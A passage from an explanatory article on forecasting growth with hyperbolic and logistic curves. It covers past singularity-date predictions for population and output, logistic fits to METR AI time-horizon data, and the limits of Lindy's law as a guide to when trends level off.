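| Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola | 2000 | World output | 2004 | Passed; growth stayed at about 3.5% |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | Population, output and stock markets | 2052 ± 10 years | Open; population growth has more than halved since 1970 |
| Korotayev | 2009 | Economic output | 2005 | Passed before publication |
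| Korotayev | 2018 | Two lists of milestones | 2027 and 2029 | Open |
| Roodman | 2020 | World output | 2047 ± 16 years | Open; growth in the 2010s was about half the required rate |
| *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* | 2025 | AI time horizons | Five dates from November 2025 to December 2027 | Three have passed |
| *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* | 2026 | Papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI | 2034 | Open |

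How closely a series followed its curve in the years before the predicted date is stronger evidence about a forecast than the passing of the date itself. Population and output had both fallen below their curves well before the predicted dates, which is also evidence against the population and output forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived. The milestone forecasts are harder to check, because someone would first have to decide which recent events count as milestones.

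### Saying when growth will level off

A curve that eventually fails can still be useful for decades. Until 2000, the 1960 formula was never wrong by more than about 14 per cent. Someone who dismissed it in 1960 because nothing can grow for ever would have been right about 2026 but had no better forecast for 1980.

People often respond to a steep AI trend by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) agrees, but objects that this does not tell anyone when the trend will bend. He cites the UN, which kept predicting that falling birth rates in various countries were about to level off, while they kept falling. Solar power forecasters likewise kept predicting that new installations would level off, but installations kept growing.

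Alexander's main example is the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. Its turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could hardly have been above four and a half hours. The next model released after the analysis was well above the curve, and by May 2026 the best horizons were too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

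Ge and colleagues had said that they were only trying to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They gave the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Their other model treats an AI's ability as the product of two logistic curves, one for basic abilities and one for reasoning, with turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. In a model like this, growth can continue as long as a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Alexander describes airspeed records the same way. As propellers, turbojets and later engines each reached a limit, a better technology took over, until the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

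Data on the existing technologies cannot show whether another one is coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field. Alexander agrees that the data cannot answer it, and he thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives the trend. In his view, anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level bears the burden of proof, and should either explain their model of AI progress or, if they treat the process as a mystery, accept a default called Lindy's law.

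Lindy's law holds that a trend will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019 and calculates that the trend will typically last another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned similarly about the Berlin Wall when it was eight years old. According to Scientific American, he gave it a 50 per cent chance of falling between 2.67 and 24 years later, and it fell after 20.

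The rule's forecast depends on the starting date. Alexander himself says the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI found such a change when reasoning models arrived in 2024, which would cut the trend's age from seven years to about two. The forecast is also very imprecise. Under the same assumptions, the 95 per cent range for how much longer a seven-year-old trend will last runs from about two months to 273 years.

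Lindy's law is a poor guide to hyperbolas in particular. In 1960 the population hyperbola seemed to have lasted almost 2,000 years, so the law would have given it a 97 per cent chance of lasting until November 2026. That was impossible, because the equation gives an infinite population at that date.

Predicting when a hyperbola will fail requires knowledge of what is growing. A forecaster in 1960 could have used the limit on births to work out that the curve would fail by about 2007, but predicting the actual break around 1970 required knowing how soon parents would start having fewer children.
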